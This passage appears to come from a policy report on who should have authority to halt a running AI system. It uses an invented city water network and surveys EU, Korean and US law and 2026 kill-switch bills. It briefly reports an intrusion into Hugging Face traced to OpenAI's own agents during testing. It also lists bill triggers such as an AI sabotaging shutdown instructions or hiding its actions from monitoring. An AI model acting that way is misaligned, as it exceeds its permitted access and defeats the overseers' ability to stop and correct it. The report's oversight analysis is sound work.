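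The operator on duty in the invented city likewise needs the authority to halt the AI without asking anyone. Suppose an alarm sounds at 3 a.m., only a manager can authorise a halt, and it takes 90 minutes to reach her. Those 90 minutes count towards the switching time in the tank calculation. If switching otherwise takes half an hour, the total is two hours, which in the earlier calculation left the AI no safe operating range in the hilly district's tank.

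The city also has to decide whose observations can trigger a halt. When the pressure gauge drifted, an operator ignored the monitor's alarm, and the halt came only after residents of top-floor flats complained. The city could let three complaints from one street trigger a halt, even if the residents know nothing about pump controllers.

Operators also need protection when they halt the AI in good faith and turn out to be wrong. At the city's alarm rates, about eleven out of twelve halts justified under the rule will turn out to be unnecessary, so a manager who punished unnecessary halts would mostly be punishing people for following the rule. The protection should not cover malicious halts, because a needless stop can also do harm.

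Protecting operators from punishment for halting an AI may not be enough. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing, yet pilots still rarely do so. Making a halt the default response to an alarm probably helps more. An operator who wants to keep the AI running would then have to write down why.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a US bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session where the committee would amend and vote on it. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a danger, and the night operator needs similar protection for acting on one.

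### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez studied what happens after an AI causes harm, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions for the remaining 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers.

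Perez kept the 1,213 incidents in which the AI was judged central to the harm. The models then classified each incident by what had stopped the system: an automatic cutoff, a company's decision, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing. In roughly 80 percent of the incidents, or about 970, nothing had stopped it. The models also assessed whether a stop would have been feasible and, if none existed, whether the missing part was technical or legal.

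The missing part depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly clear legal authority, since somebody could have intervened. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, it was mostly the technical means of stopping them. If water networks also lack the technical means, a law that authorizes officials to halt an AI will achieve little until engineers have built the relay and the fallback.

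Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems. Perez treats this as an early sign of the problem AI agents will pose. It may also have a simpler explanation, since a driverless car that has hit something is easier to notice than a biased score in an office computer.

The database is a poor basis for estimating how often stops fail in general. It contains only publicly reported incidents, and a water company that halts its AI before anything goes wrong is unlikely to make the news. Some harms, such as collisions, are also over before anyone could act. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to known incidents, and the share for all dangerous malfunctions could be much lower.

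The coding has weaknesses too. Even models from rival companies can share mistakes, so Claude and Codex may agree on a wrong answer. Judging whether a stop would have been feasible means guessing about events that did not happen, based on whatever the reports contain. Perez fixed the questions in advance and judged the hard cases himself, but he settled the rules for resolving disagreements only after both models had finished and he had looked at a preview of 200 incidents. He reports that the preview did not influence the findings.

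The study also contains few language-model agents with cloud accounts, the kind that now worry lawmakers. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic because they pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, so the results for agentic systems may not apply to language-model agents.

The 40 AI governance instruments in Perez's survey include laws, international agreements and companies' own policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI. None fully specifies how different parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

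### Stop buttons in European and Korean law

The best-known requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk AI must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk AI includes AI used as a safety component in managing water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. This probably covers an AI that could leave a district without water, but not one that only forecasts the water company's electricity bill.

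Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI, to suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence this requires, or when the system may resume. National regulators can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but may give it up to 15 working days to comply. An AI that chooses pump commands every five minutes would make about 6,000 decisions in those three weeks.

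The Act does not define a safe state either. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but does not require them. A city could therefore buy an AI with a stop button that satisfies Article 14 and have nothing ready to take over when somebody presses it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

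EU trading firms have had a more precise duty since 2018. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the source of the trading limits described earlier, requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

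The trading rule is easier to test than the AI Act's because it specifies both the action and what it applies to. An inspector can ask a firm to cancel a set of test orders and time how long it takes. But cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm in Knight Capital's position would still own the shares it had bought by mistake. An equivalent rule for the water network would require cutting off the AI's commands and deleting those already stored in the pumps.

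South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI and similar services. According to Perez, the provision applies only when a government agency requests a shutdown. It therefore does little to help an engineer at a K-water plant who notices something odd at night and has to decide alone whether to halt the system.

### American law before 2026

Perez found that no American law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. The government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order from the same month recognises the risks of advanced AI but does not establish who may halt a system.

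Regulators can sometimes act under older laws. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law to order a photo company called Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on pictures collected without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the models. But models are easy to copy, and the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything.

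In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". They would also have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September. The infrastructure clause addressed the right problem but gave the task to developers, who may not know which of their customers use the models to run equipment such as pumps.

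Older safety law handles safe shutdown better. Perez notes that when a court stops dangerous work at an American plant, federal law requires the shutdown to be safe. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, Canadian and American regulators wrote rules about what must hold a stopped train in place. A rule for AI in infrastructure could similarly require the utility to have its fallback running before the AI is turned off, unless the AI is doing immediate harm.

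Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires an organisation that lets an AI control a critical facility to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards such as NIST's. The law leaves most of the policy's content, including any shutdown procedure, to the operator.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, described earlier, is much more specific about when and how to take control of a process back from an AI. But it is advice, and it sets no penalty for a utility that ignores it.

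### The proposals of 2026

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would not get direct access to its servers.

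Possible triggers for an order include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or ignoring instructions while working in critical infrastructure. Officials could also act if an AI's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a company might first have to limit access or turn off one capability. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify affected users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check compliance through audits, operating data and inspections.

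The first group of triggers lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but the evidence for them will often be in the developer's logs. According to Broadband Breakfast, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if officials depend on that report to learn of the danger.

The bill covers a system only if training it used more than $100 million worth of computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Small models like K-water's would be far below both limits. The bill would usually affect a water company as a customer of a large model, when an order to the developer cut off the AI service it used.

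The bill might also fail to cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. A covered incident has to occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to other users. The break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). A company that earns $500 million a year from AI takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be almost 15 times its daily AI revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay while contesting the order.

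Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

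Paul objects more to the scope of the requirement than to the idea. Congress has mandated stopping equipment before. In 1893, it required interstate railways to fit brakes that let the driver control a train's speed. That law specified one kind of equipment for one kind of machine, whereas a law on "advanced AI" has to define which systems it covers and what stopping means for each.

Two further proposals appeared in November: recommendations from California's governor and an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act. Both include emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, describes both and criticises them for not specifying what evidence would count as an emergency.

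| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | An emergency, as the developer judges it | Blocked in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" | Outline published |
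| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Not enacted; the next governor plans to work on them from January |

A different approach is to make AI agents easier to identify. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and runs them, and letting people revoke their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The act would not give anyone the power to order a halt, but an official or a utility must identify an agent before cutting off its access.

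Congress may also limit what states can do. As originally written, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, so it is unclear how the bill would affect a California shutdown power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

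Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu will join the House leadership, which improves the bill's chances. But Giella recalls that before the election President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

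### Government, developer or operator

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who should trigger a kill switch, what it should shut off and when its use is justified. The candidates to trigger it are the government, the company that developed the AI and the organisation that operates it.

Government control makes most sense when a danger is spread across many companies, or when the developer has a reason to keep going. Suppose a fault in a shared model would cause $2 billion in damage, and a one-day halt would cost the developer $1 million in lost sales and its customers $5 million. Halting is worthwhile overall if the probability of the fault is above 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3 percent. But if the developer expects to pay for only 1 percent of the damage, or $20 million, halting is worthwhile for the developer only if the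 probability is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, the developer would keep the model running even though halting it would be better overall.

An official may also order too many halts if they expect blame for a disaster but not for the harm a halt causes, or too few if they fear the companies' anger. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who spoke to Reason, thinks a government switch is unlikely to work fast enough against a cyber intrusion and is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

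Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a mandatory shutdown switch. According to Giella, he argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so the debate shows "how nontechnical various people are". Monitoring is necessary, because a switch is useless if nobody notices the danger. But his argument concerns AI that escapes human control, and a water company also needs a way to halt an AI that is under control but pumps too little water.

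Government halts can also be hard to review in time. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government suspended deepwater drilling. A court blocked the suspension, and the government withdrew it and issued another. One study that Perez cites put the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. A second spill might have done more harm, but the dispute shows why a government order should state its evidence and set an early date for review.

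Developers know their models best and can halt every copy they host within minutes. Kennedy's bill relies on this. But in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A switch that only OpenAI could use would not have helped during those four days.

That incident is the best argument for giving operators a switch. The people at the affected site can see the damage and often have the fastest way to limit it. In the city, they also know how full the tanks are and whether the fallback is working, which the developer and officials in the capital will not. But an operator cannot halt copies of the model elsewhere, and may not hear that the same fault has appeared at another utility. An operator who depends on the AI may also be as hesitant to halt it as a developer would be.

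Perez proposes both a duty to maintain the ability to halt an AI agent at every point where somebody can do so, and an emergency government power over infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. The Brown University paper found that officials currently have no quick legal way to cut a data centre's electricity, so the emergency power would need new law.

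Letting any one of several parties order a halt works like the one-out-of-two detector design. Suppose the operator, the developer and the government each miss a real danger one time in five, and each orders one needless halt in ten years. If they judge independently, all three miss the danger only one time in 125, but there are three needless halts in ten years instead of one. This is a good trade-off for a plant with a working fallback. The improvement will be much smaller if all three rely on the developer's data, which is a practical reason for the right of access that Perez proposes.

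### Halting authority in the water network

The city can authorize each person to order only the kinds of halt they are able to judge. Its rules should be strictest for halting the pumps, because residents depend on the water but not on the AI.

| Who decides | What they may halt | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty | The AI, in one district or all ten | One alarm, or a reading they cannot explain |
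| Operator on duty | A single pump | Danger to a worker or to the pump |
| Duty manager, with the water quality officer | All pumping in a district | Signs of contamination |
| AI supplier | One version of the model | A fault at any customer |
| Government | The model at every customer | A danger at several companies, or a supplier that refuses to act |

In the last two rows, the city does not control the timing. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to warn the control room before withdrawing a model, and to let the fallback take over first unless the AI is already doing harm. The city cannot negotiate these terms with the government, so a law that allows emergency orders should include them.

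A supplier that can halt a model should not be able to switch it back on at the plant, since the supplier cannot see the tanks. If the operator halted the AI because of a strange reading, the supplier's assurance that the model is working properly does not explain the reading. The person who signs the gate for the AI's return should require either an explanation or the two clean checks described earlier, no matter who ordered the halt.
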